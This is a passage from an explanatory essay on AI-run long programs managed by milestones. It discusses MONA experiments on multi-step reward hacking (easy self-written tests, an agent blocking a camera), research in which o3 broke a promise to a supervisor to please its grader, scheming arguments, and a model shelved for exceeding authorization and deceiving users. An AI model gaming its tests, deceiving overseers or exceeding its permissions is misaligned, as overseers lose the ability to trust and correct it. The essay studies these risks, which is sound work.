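The idea goes back to 2014, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which would take whichever action they expected a human overseer to rate most highly after thinking about it at length. Christiano expected mistakes in this design to do limited damage. If the overseer was careless, the agent would be a careless assistant, whereas an agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem. The drawback is that an approval-directed agent acts only on ideas that both it and the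 overseer think are good.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks they designed to allow multi-step hacking. In one, the AI model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve simple programming problems in two steps. It first turned a written description into ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code.

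When the agent wrote the tests, another AI model scored them. It checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. So an agent asked to write a program that recognizes prime numbers could test it only on 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are all prime. Every test would be correct, and a program that always answered "yes" would pass them all.

Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were easy to pass, often all with the same answer, and then simple programs that passed them. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on thorough held-out tests. The agent trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times and gave both the same feedback. The only difference was that ordinary training also counted the reward for the program toward the earlier step of writing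 the tests.

The result closely fits the pattern of milestone gaming, since the agent that scored better on the measure did the job worse. But neither method rewarded the agent for writing thorough tests, so MONA probably did not teach it to do so, and may only have avoided teaching it to write easy ones. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They think this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

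The second task took place in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares that an agent moves around. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task when it detected a box going in, so the designers expected the agent to push in one box. An agent that first blocked the camera's view with a box could push in two. In the published version, the task lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalty never exceeds 0.5 points. The agent therefore earns at least 1.5 points for pushing in two boxes and less than 1 for pushing in one.

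An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. The approval the MONA agent received was calculated from an agent that already behaved as intended, so the approval was ideal.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. When the errors were larger, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but the agent blocked the camera if the horizon was too long. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon in between that gave good results without hacking. But they knew which hack to look for, and a developer who did not would have trouble telling when the horizon had become too long.

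In a third experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training also led to a multi-step hack and MONA prevented it.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it is meant to remove. They are much weaker evidence about long programs, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the longer task was a toy problem.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer who has to predict the future will sometimes be wrong, so it seems sensible to check the predictions against what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in which a second AI model, which was not in training, finished the task after the agent took its first step. The approval the agent received depended on how well the task turned out.

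The hacking came back even though the agent still trained on only one step and could not coordinate with its later self. The agent learned to use its first step to influence the second model, which then completed the hack without being trained to do so. A short horizon therefore gives little protection if the approval itself carries information back from the outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

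| Basis for approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rejects plans the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be to the agent | Limited by what the overseer can foresee |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | May predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
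| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The result in the real world | Same incentives as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The judgment can take a lot of time and resources because it happens during training, when nobody is waiting for the agent to act. A developer could commission months of research into whether one kind of step is wise. The agent could also explain its reasons, although this gives it more chances to mislead the overseer within a single step.

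The ban on using results is a serious limitation for a long program. An overseer who wrongly believes that mangroves thrive on mudflats will approve of planting there, and the agent will learn to do it. The overseer could learn of the mistake from the dead seedlings, but basing approval on them would again give the agent an incentive to influence how the ministry counts seedlings. The overseer might partly solve this by studying older plantations that the agent had no part in. This would work for a familiar problem such as mudflats, but not for a program that attempts something new.

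### Can a machine learn to approve?

People cannot review every step when an agent takes millions, so an AI model would probably have to learn to give the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this on the camera task.

Heath first analyzed the data that the original researchers had released. They confirm the published contrast, but they are not an independent repeat of the training. Heath then trained new agents with several kinds of approver, including one that learned from examples. The first two rows below come from the released data and the last from Heath's best run with a learned approver:

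| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent did not hack when trained with the learned approver, but it also failed to complete the task in most attempts. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The approver may have prevented hacking, or its signal may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

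These were small pilot runs, and Heath tried most arrangements only once. The best run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or started to hack.

The approver also had help that a real one might not get. It used two simple models, one estimating how likely a step was to belong to the intended behavior and the other how likely it was to belong to the hack. Somebody had to know what the hack looked like to label the examples, so the experiment did not test MONA's main attraction, which is that it should work even when nobody can recognize the hack.

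### What the method leaves out

MONA does nothing to prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, an agent could store the answers to its own tests, as the fake compiler in SpecBench did. A separate penalty for long code discouraged this.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that hacks within one step are usually easier to detect and prevent, provided the steps are small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They admit this is a practical argument, not a guarantee. A very capable agent might do serious harm in one short step, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be to prevent that. In a program of many stages, shorter steps also make more of the planning depend on the overseer's approval.

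The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult or impossible to learn under MONA, because no human overseer would have seen its value in advance. A program could lose a great deal this way if its best plan shows no output for several stages, as in the ten-stage model, and the overseer does not see why. An agent trained with MONA can still do better than people, for example by working faster or proposing ideas that people would not have had but can recognize as good.

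Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still find and correct most reward hacking, and they advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare, disguised failures. Ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor.

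Agents have become far more capable since then, but the argument about cost still applies wherever developers can see the hacking. Some safety researchers doubt that MONA would be worthwhile even for AI systems that do much of the safety research. They expect long-run hacking in such systems to be visible and think developers would gain more from measures such as closer monitoring or using weaker models where possible.

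Supporters answer that developers may see the damage without recognizing its cause. An agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. When the programs fail months later, the developers blame the difficulty of anticipating everything. If an agent trained with MONA wrote code that failed less often, the comparison would reveal a problem that nobody had identified. Developers could test this claim on real software projects, which would be much more informative than another gridworld experiment.

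### Short training and long goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent trained on short steps may still develop long-term goals. If the overseer approves of steps that will lead to a healthy forest, an agent that wants to predict the approval has to think about which steps will do that. It may end up planning decades ahead, and perhaps caring about the result.

Ngo supported this with a piece of mathematics. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in situation s. Now give a long-horizon agent this reward, where s′ is the next situation and a′ is any action available there:

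R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M(s′, a′))

The long-run value of each action is then exactly M(s, a), because the best approval available at the next step cancels out. The same behavior is therefore best under both kinds of training, so if one leads to dangerous plans, the other should too.

The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot interfere with its own feedback. Ngo accepted this but thought an agent was unlikely to discover such interference by accident during training. The MONA experiments are some evidence against that view, because ordinary training led agents to block a camera and weaken their own tests. But those tasks were small, and the researchers had deliberately left interference possible.

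Ngo also thought that a clever agent could manipulate an overseer who never saw any results. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If they imagine it accurately, the propaganda may influence them to approve the paragraph. If they can't, they may also be unable to judge whether the book will be good.

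Defenders of short steps reply that errors in a long-run reward are likely to do more harm than errors in an overseer's approval. A small error in a long-run reward can give an agent reason to deceive people or gather power, since both help with almost any distant goal. An error in approval does this only if the overseer approves of the deception or power-gathering, step after step. This is a good reason to expect fewer disasters from approval, but it depends on the overseer understanding what each step does.

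Even if the overseer is reliable, the AI's goals remain uncertain. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training an AI system to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond its training task, which could motivate it to fake good behavior. His argument also covers short tasks meant to produce long-term planning, which is what MONA offers. The essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* goes further, arguing that nearly every reward function now in use would eventually produce an AI system that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to do serious harm. If that is right, shortening the horizon would not solve the problem.

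Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not guarantee what goals an agent will have. It removes one training incentive for long schemes, but an agent may have acquired goals elsewhere, for example when its developers tried to give it a particular character. Those goals could help or harm a long program. An agent that cared about the forest might notice when an approved step was about to damage it, but one that cared about something slightly different might use the same foresight to get around the overseer.

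## Would a program lasting generations lose its purpose if AI ran it by milestones?

Nobody has run a century-long program with AI, so the prediction that one would lose its purpose rests on argument rather than past cases. The argument has four premises, and the program loses its purpose only if all of them hold. The most doubtful premise is that nobody would notice the damage in time. AI could make people more likely to notice it by checking far more than they can, or less likely by working faster than anyone can learn from the results.

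### The argument

Suppose a ministry plans to restore the mangroves along its whole coast over 100 years. It lets AI systems choose the sites, direct the planting and report progress, and it judges them each year by milestones. The argument then goes:

1. Nobody can see the finished forest when they decide where to plant, so the goal lies beyond the horizon of every decision.
2. The ministry selects AI systems for meeting milestones, both when it trains them and when it decides which ones to keep.
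3. The milestones leave out things the forest needs, and the systems can meet the milestones faster by neglecting those things.
4. Nobody notices the damage while there is still time to repair it.

No AI system has to deceive anyone for this to happen.

Christiano made a similar argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure". Trial and error works well for any goal with a quick measure. An AI system can learn to win a voter's support by trying thousands of messages, but it cannot learn this way to help the voter work out which candidate would be good for the country, because no quick result shows whether it succeeded. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap in how well these two kinds of goal can be pursued. People would adopt better measures and new rules, which would help for a while, but the systems would eventually become too complicated to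 understand or correct. Since people would also be getting richer, even well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) adds a reason why people might be unable to step in. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, people lose much of the influence they had from being needed. On the mangrove coast, villagers can refuse to plant a mudflat they know is barren, or at least complain, but a planting machine will do neither.

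Both accounts are about whole societies and are based on reasoning rather than experiments. A single program is easier to rescue because the society around it can still stop it.

### How far away is the goal?

Developers already face this problem with chatbots. Advice about a marriage may take months to show its effect, while a rater can say at once which of two replies sounds better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training therefore replaces the delayed goal with whatever signal is plentiful. They add that tests of single conversations miss harm that builds up over many conversations, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

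The mangrove program has an advantage over a single conversation because its stages overlap. By year 40, the ministry can see what became of everything it planted in the first 15 years. The people who make the first plantings cannot see the final result, but their successors can learn from the early stands. A program that does something only once provides no earlier results to learn from. For example, engineers who seal an underground store of nuclear waste would have to wait a few thousand years to find out whether it leaked.

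### Does training make an AI aim at the score?

An AI system that is trying to keep a forest healthy and one that is trying to get a high score behave alike as long as the score rewards what the forest needs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell such systems apart. They changed what an AI model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training.

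The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The choice doesn't affect how the code runs, so if each copy uses the style its grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

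Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, the leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over the training run. Training apparently made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

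The researchers then tested something more serious than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise in the following share of attempts:

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
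| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty had come to depend on what it thought would score well, rather than simply declining. A system like this might look after the unmeasured parts of a forest only if it expected somebody to grade them.

This is strong evidence about one training run, but the tasks were short and OpenAI's released models also receive safety training. The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The strength of the tendency also evidently varies a great deal between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average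 shift toward the grader's favorite style was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2.

Long programs might encourage an AI system to figure out what its grader wants, because they involve many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work on every kind of task. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be practiced in 100 attempts, but the habit of figuring out what the grader wants can help in all 10,000.

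A toy model in *Physics of RL* similarly suggests that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at first. Neither result shows how much variety this would take in a real system.

### Losing things by accident

Selection can damage a program even if no AI system cares about its score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody rewards, provided it tends to occur in attempts that score well. They describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is:

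change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success / average success

Suppose an agent skips the ground survey in 20% of its practice attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.9, because planting starts sooner, and the others earn 0.6. The average reward is 0.66, and the covariance between skipping the survey and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.048. If training copied each attempt in proportion to its reward, the share without a survey would rise by 0.048/0.66, from 20% to about 27%. After ten such rounds it would be over 90%, although surveys were not a criterion for the reward. Real training uses a more complicated rule, but Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely matched how traits changed in the language models they trained.

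The same mathematics can help developers prevent such losses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning, and how much reward it brings, to predict how it will change during training. In its equation, reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores among attempts at the same task. Across 318 training runs, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The developers used such predictions to suppress habits they disliked, including needless formatting.

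The equation also implies that a milestone no longer exerts pressure once every attempt scores the same on it, but a ministry that keeps raising its targets maintains that pressure. However, developers can predict and suppress only the habits they think to look for, and a skipped survey is harder to recognize as a problem than bad formatting.

Selection also continues after training if the ministry gives next year's work to whichever system met this year's target. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that an AI system's motives could change while it is in use, for example as copies pass information to one another. Tests on its first day would then poorly predict its later behavior. The ministry would also replace its AI systems many times over a century, so no single test could cover the whole program.

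### What the Millennium Development Goals left out

In September 2000, world leaders signed the Millennium Declaration, a broad statement on peace, poverty, human rights and the environment. Officials turned part of it into eight Millennium Development Goals with numerical targets, most of them for 2015. Governments tried to use this short list of targets to steer much of the world's effort against poverty. The effort lasted fifteen years, much less than a century, but few programs have guided as many governments with such a small set of measures.

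The United Nations' *The Millennium Development Goals Report 2015* gives these results:

| Target | Start | Latest | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the share of people in developing regions in extreme poverty | 47% (1990) | 14% (2015) | Yes |
| Halve the share of people without an improved water source | 24% (1990) | 9% (2015) | Yes |
| Cut the death rate of children under five by two thirds | 90 per 1,000 births (1990) | 43 (2015) | No |
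| Cut the death rate of mothers by three quarters | 380 per 100,000 births (1990) | 210 (2013) | No |

The targets did not cause all of this, since much of the fall in poverty came from economic growth in China that began long before 2000. In *Change of Pace*, McArthur and Rasmussen compared progress after 2000 with earlier trends and estimated that the acceleration saved at least 21 million lives. New money for vaccines and AIDS treatment arrived in the same years, and it is hard to say how much of it the goals attracted.

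A water source, such as a piped supply or a covered well, counted as "improved" if it was built to keep out contamination, whether or not the water was clean. By 2015, 91% of people had one. The World Health Organization and UNICEF later applied a stricter standard, which required water to be available at home when needed and free of contamination. Only 71% of people had water that met this standard in 2015.

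The education target was for every child to complete primary school, but it did not cover what they learned. UNESCO estimated in 2014 that 250 million children were not learning basic reading and mathematics, including about 130 million in primary school. In women's health, governments had agreed on a broad program at a conference in Cairo in 1994, but the goals at first covered only deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. A target for access to reproductive health care came only in 2007.

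In *The Power of Numbers*, Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein (2014) reviewed case studies of the targets and concluded that the effects varied by goal, but that all the targets diverted attention from other important objectives and changed how people thought about development. Some indicators were badly chosen. Other faults, in their view, come with any set of global numerical targets, because the simplicity that makes them useful for rallying support also makes them poor instructions for policy.

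However, the goals did include part of the program's purpose, such as children surviving to the age of five, just as the English hospital targets included shorter waits for patients. The omissions also came to light, because researchers outside the program surveyed households and tested pupils, and critics published what they found. The goals that replaced these in 2015 included targets for learning and safe water.

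### Could people keep hold of the purpose?

A long program gives people many chances to notice that something is wrong. Suppose each year's review has only a 5% chance of revealing that the forest is failing. If the reviews are independent, the chance that none reveals it in 14 years is 0.95¹⁴, or about one half, and the chance that none reveals it in a century is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1%. But much of the damage may be beyond repair by the time a review reveals the problem.

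Later reviewers may also have lower expectations. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out in 1995 that each generation of researchers tended to treat the fish stocks of their early careers as normal, so a long decline looked small to everyone who lived through part of it. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. AI might help, because it could compare the coast with a century of surveys as easily as with last year's.

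The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed using AI without giving any one system a whole program to run. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he describes an arrangement in which some AI systems propose plans, others criticize them, people choose among them, and separate systems carry out the parts. People hold the long-run goal, and an AI system that surveys one bay has no reason to pursue the century's total.

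Drexler's proposal would weaken the pressure on any single system to optimize for the program's score, but it would still need milestones because somebody has to decide whether each bounded task went well. Soviet planners also divided the work into bounded tasks and kept the goal for themselves, and the sheet steel still came out too thick. SpecBench showed that parts that pass their own tests can fail when combined. The proposal also needs people who study the plans and understand the criticism, and a ministry under pressure to save money may stop paying for them.

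A ministry can give AI the reason for a target along with the number, which is another advantage over Soviet mills. Today's models can explain why a forester would not plant a mudflat, which the systems of 2019, when Christiano wrote, could not. But a model that understands a purpose may still ignore it. In one attempt that Højmark and colleagues published, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure, but it reasoned that its work would probably be graded on whether the tests passed, and broke its promise.

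Inspection could also become much cheaper. India's national auditor had 153 plantations checked by satellite, while an AI system could examine every plantation in the country each month and read all the paperwork. If this costs little, the ministry would no longer have to rely on seedling counts just because they are the easiest thing to measure. This seems the best reason to think someone might notice if the program lost its purpose. Cheaper inspection helps with anything an inspector knows to look for, as Beam's developers did with formatting, but it does not reveal an omission nobody has thought of.

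### Speed, scale and shared blind spots

AI could also take away some of the protection of a slow program, which has time to find mistakes in its early stages and avoid them in later ones. Suppose planting on the wrong ground becomes obvious after five years. A ministry that plants 1% of its coast each year will have planted 5% by then and can change its method for the rest. If AI and machines let it plant 20% a year, it will have planted the whole coast before anyone sees the mistake.

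Running many copies of one AI system creates a different danger because they may all make the same mistake. If each of 100 field offices has a 10% chance of misjudging which ground is suitable, and people run the offices and judge independently, about ten offices will get it wrong. Their failures will show up in comparison with healthy stands nearby. If copies of one model run all the offices and make the same judgment, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will fail. The expected loss is the same, but if every office fails, there will be no healthy stands for comparison.

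Shared blind spots affect inspection as well. If three independent reviewers each miss a fault 30% of the time, all three will miss it in about 3% of cases, but three copies of one reviewer could all miss it in 30%. The hopeful calculation about a century of reviews assumed the reviews were independent, so it would fail if one kind of model did them all.

Greater ability might itself make an AI more dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system will cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Random or simple behavior is safe in their model because doing great harm takes skill.

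They compare two useless ways of running things. An AI system that acts at random achieves little and leaves the world roughly as it was. One that skillfully pursues an arbitrary objective turns the world into something people do not want. Let u be the value of the result in the second case, with an allowance for how much it varies, and let v be the lowest value that counts as safe. Let p be the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome named in advance. A safe objective must then contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want, where

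D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))

D grows as safe results become rarer among the results of arbitrary objectives. Dividing by p accounts for the long list of alternatives needed, since most good outcomes will turn out to be unattainable.

With v at 0.5, u at 0.01 and p at one in a million, D is about 2.3 and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes, or about the size of a small digital photograph. The requirement becomes impossible only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this, or if p is much smaller. Marklund and colleagues think real cases are like that. They suggest that describing one outcome for an AI system that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

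Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. In practice, someone who knows that one dead mudflat is bad can infer that the next one is bad too. A second theorem assumes the system generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, which is still more restrictive than how people or language models learn. How much information an objective needs under more realistic assumptions is still unknown.

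For a program run by milestones, the more important assumption is that the objective never changes. The theorems cover an AI system that receives its objective before it learns about the world and then finds the best possible plan for it, so they do not apply to a ministry that reviews its targets every few years. Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the objective could help, but leave open when it would be enough. They also prove that a system with limited ability can do better than no system at all, even if its objective contains very little information. The theorems are a good reason not to give a very powerful optimizer the same numerical target for a century, but they do not show that a program with changing milestones must fail.

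### Losing a goal or changing it

A program can also depart from its founders' intentions because people decide to change its goal. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio and turned to birth defects after a vaccine arrived in 1955. It had not lost its purpose, because the original purpose was largely achieved and its leaders announced the new one.

The mangrove ministry might make a similar choice. In year 60, with the sea rising, people on the coast might decide they would rather have sea walls and farmland than a forest. The founders have no obvious right to overrule them. An AI system that kept planting mangroves anyway would preserve the original goal by taking the decision away from the people who live there.

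The change is legitimate if the people affected know what the program was for, understand what they are giving up and can refuse. There should also be a reason for it other than making the milestones easier to meet. If the ministry redefines "forest" to include bare plots because its survival figures look bad, it has lost the goal, even if it publishes the new definition. Soviet officials made this kind of change when they let a ministry keep inflated prices to protect its output figures.

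Some cases are harder to judge. If planting failed decades ago, people who grew up beside bare mudflats may not miss the mangroves, and may vote to abandon them. Their choice would be free, but it would partly result from the earlier failure. If AI systems also wrote the reports and school lessons about the coast, the vote would be weaker evidence that people had really changed the goal. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this on a larger scale, because they argue that AI can influence the culture in which people form their wishes.

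## Which arrangements keep milestones tied to the goal?

Managers of a long program can hide some of its checks, pay for results later, let an outsider decide when a stage is finished, revise the milestones, or score the condition each stage leaves behind. Each arrangement addresses a particular failure and has its own weaknesses, and researchers have tested few of them over long periods. The clearest success is in mathematics, where AI agents in 2026 completed computer-checked versions of two very long proofs by meeting thousands of small milestones. This worked because a computer could check every milestone completely.

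### Checks the worker cannot see

Hidden checks discourage gaming and the more innocent habit of working only on what is measured. A planting crew that does not know which plots an inspector will visit has to plant all of them properly. Manheim points out that this works only if people understand the goal without being told the measure. Otherwise the rewards seem arbitrary, and nobody knows what to aim for.

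Secret measures also become known over time. Each payment gives the crew a clue about what the inspector checked, and an inspector whose own record depends on the crew's results has a reason to tell them. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when managers use them once and then replace them, as schools do with exam questions.

Even when AI developers hide a test completely from an agent, they may still use the scores to choose between versions of it. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an agent, and each would pass half of all possible tests in the long run. On a hidden set of 100 tests, the luckiest version will pass about 62. That version is no better than the others, so a developer who keeps it because of its score is selecting only for luck. A second hidden set, used only once at the end, would reveal this.

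An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested. The news site Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is unusually aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well only to pass the test. Finding a gap also does not close it. When SpecBench's designers showed agents more of the combined-feature tests, the database improved but the compiler did not.

### Choosing the measure afterward

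Managers can also announce several measures but leave their weights undecided until later, which gives people less reason to game any one of them. Manheim recommends leaving only part of the scheme open, such as the weights or the option to drop a measure that people have clearly gamed. Somebody outside the program should make the later decision, because its managers might pick whatever makes them look good.

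The ministry can instead use a lottery to choose which requirement to reward. Suppose it sets four requirements for a planting site: the right species, the right height above the tide, proper spacing and living seedlings after a year. When the year is up, it draws one at random and pays the contractor a $10,000 bonus if that requirement was met. Skipping one requirement carries a one-in-four chance of losing the bonus, so the contractor comes out ahead on average only if skipping it saves more than $2,500. The ministry has to inspect only the requirement it draws.

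The drawback is that a contractor who met three requirements may get nothing, while one who met only one may get everything. Manheim warns that people often find such schemes unfair and that uncertain rewards may motivate them less. The paper supports its advice with reasoning and examples but does not compare the methods experimentally. Neither method protects anything missing from the list.

### Paying when the results are in

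Holding back payment addresses the short horizon. The survival rates that Wodehouse and Rayment found for mangroves show how much difference it could make. Suppose planting a seedling costs 10 cents, and the ministry pays either 30 cents for each one planted or $1 for each one that survives. For every 100 seedlings, the contractor's profit would be:

| | Mudflat | Middle of the mangrove zone |
|---|---|---|
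| Survivors | 1.4 | 30 |
| Profit if paid for planting | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Profit if paid for survivors | −$8.60 | $20.00 |

Paying only for surviving seedlings makes planting on the mudflat unprofitable, even for a contractor who cares nothing about forests. But if the contractor has to borrow at 10% a year and wait three years, the ministry must pay about $1.33 per survivor to make up for the delay. The contractor also bears the risk that a storm kills the seedlings, which a small firm may be unable to afford. Most seedlings that die do so in the first year, so a short delay would catch most of the bad planting. No contractor could wait 25 years for payment to see whether the stand resembles a natural forest.

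Development impact bonds apply the same idea to aid. An investor pays for a project at the start, and a donor repays the investor only if the project achieves agreed results. One of the first ran from 2015 to 2018 in the Indian state of Rajasthan. It tied most of the repayment to how much children learned and the rest to how many girls enrolled. Educate Girls, the charity that ran the project, reached 160% of its learning target, measured against similar schools outside the project. The result is encouraging, but the bond's own contribution is unknown because nobody ran the same project with ordinary funding. Manheim notes that such bonds need a measure that gives a result quickly when the bond matures. These bonds extend the horizon by a few years at most.

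Delaying an AI system's reward during training also restores the incentive that MONA removes, and a human contractor whose payment is delayed has the same reason to interfere with the count. Delayed rewards and payments therefore need to be based on a later count that the recipient cannot influence.

### Gates that a schedule cannot open

A gate is a point that a program may pass only when the evidence satisfies a reviewer, even if the program is behind schedule. It addresses the pressure on managers to accept weak evidence when they are late. A gate offers little protection if the reviewer is also responsible for the schedule. Before the Challenger accident, the manager who had placed a launch constraint on the shuttle's seals could waive it himself, and did so for six flights in a row.

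After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set technical requirements, be the only body that could waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the managers trying to meet the February 2004 deadline could not have decided alone how to classify the foam strike of October 2002.

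NASA adopted a version of this idea, and a launch review in June 2006 tested it. Foam had come off the tank again on the first flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to recommend launching the next flight, because foam from another part of the tank might break off. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait on the space station for rescue, and that more delay would crowd the remaining flights before the fleet retired in 2010. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely.

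The new arrangement partly worked. In 1986, the engineers' objections never reached the officials who approved the launch, but in 2006 Griffin, who was responsible for the decision, heard the objections and had to answer them. He still approved the launch, partly because of the schedule. The shuttle's safe return is little evidence that he judged the risk correctly, since 24 shuttle flights had also returned before Challenger.

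Independence can also bias a reviewer toward caution. A reviewer who would share the blame for a disaster, but not for a delay, has a reason to refuse approval too often. Agreeing on the passing standard before anyone sees the results limits this bias and makes it harder for the program's managers to argue for a lower standard.

### A canceled release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent case of a release standard taking priority over a schedule. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Milwaukee Sun) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but fell short in staying within its authorization and in telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.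 *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back.

A test of finished work alone might have favored this model, because an agent that exceeds its user's permissions can complete tasks that a more careful agent would stop and ask about. OpenAI tested for this behavior separately and gave the results more weight than the model's gains elsewhere, even though a cancellation was especially awkward so soon before its developer conference. Six weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had publicly linked the pace of its work to its safeguards, which may have made the decision easier.

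However, OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and controlled the schedule. Outsiders cannot tell from a single refusal how strict the standard is or how many doubtful models have passed it. The company also lost less by waiting than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private firm should not make the decision. This objection will matter most when a company is behind its competitors and has nothing else to sell.

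### Revising the milestones

Hidden checks and strict gates do not help if the milestone no longer tracks the goal. Managers need to compare the two from time to time, and Manheim advises them to schedule these reviews in advance. A useful review looks at results downstream of the milestone. If a sales bonus has made staff too pushy, for example, fewer customers will come back.

The mangrove ministry could revisit a random sample of old sites. Suppose that 60 of 100 sites that met their milestone in one decade are healthy ten years later, but only 35 of 100 from the next decade are. The field offices have met the same milestone throughout, but meeting it is now a much weaker sign of a healthy forest. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the ministry should find out what has changed.

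Reviewers should also check how people are using a measure. Manheim describes a reading test for young British pupils that researchers had found useful for identifying children at risk of falling behind. Officials soon used the same test to judge teachers and schools, which gave teachers a reason to prepare children for it.

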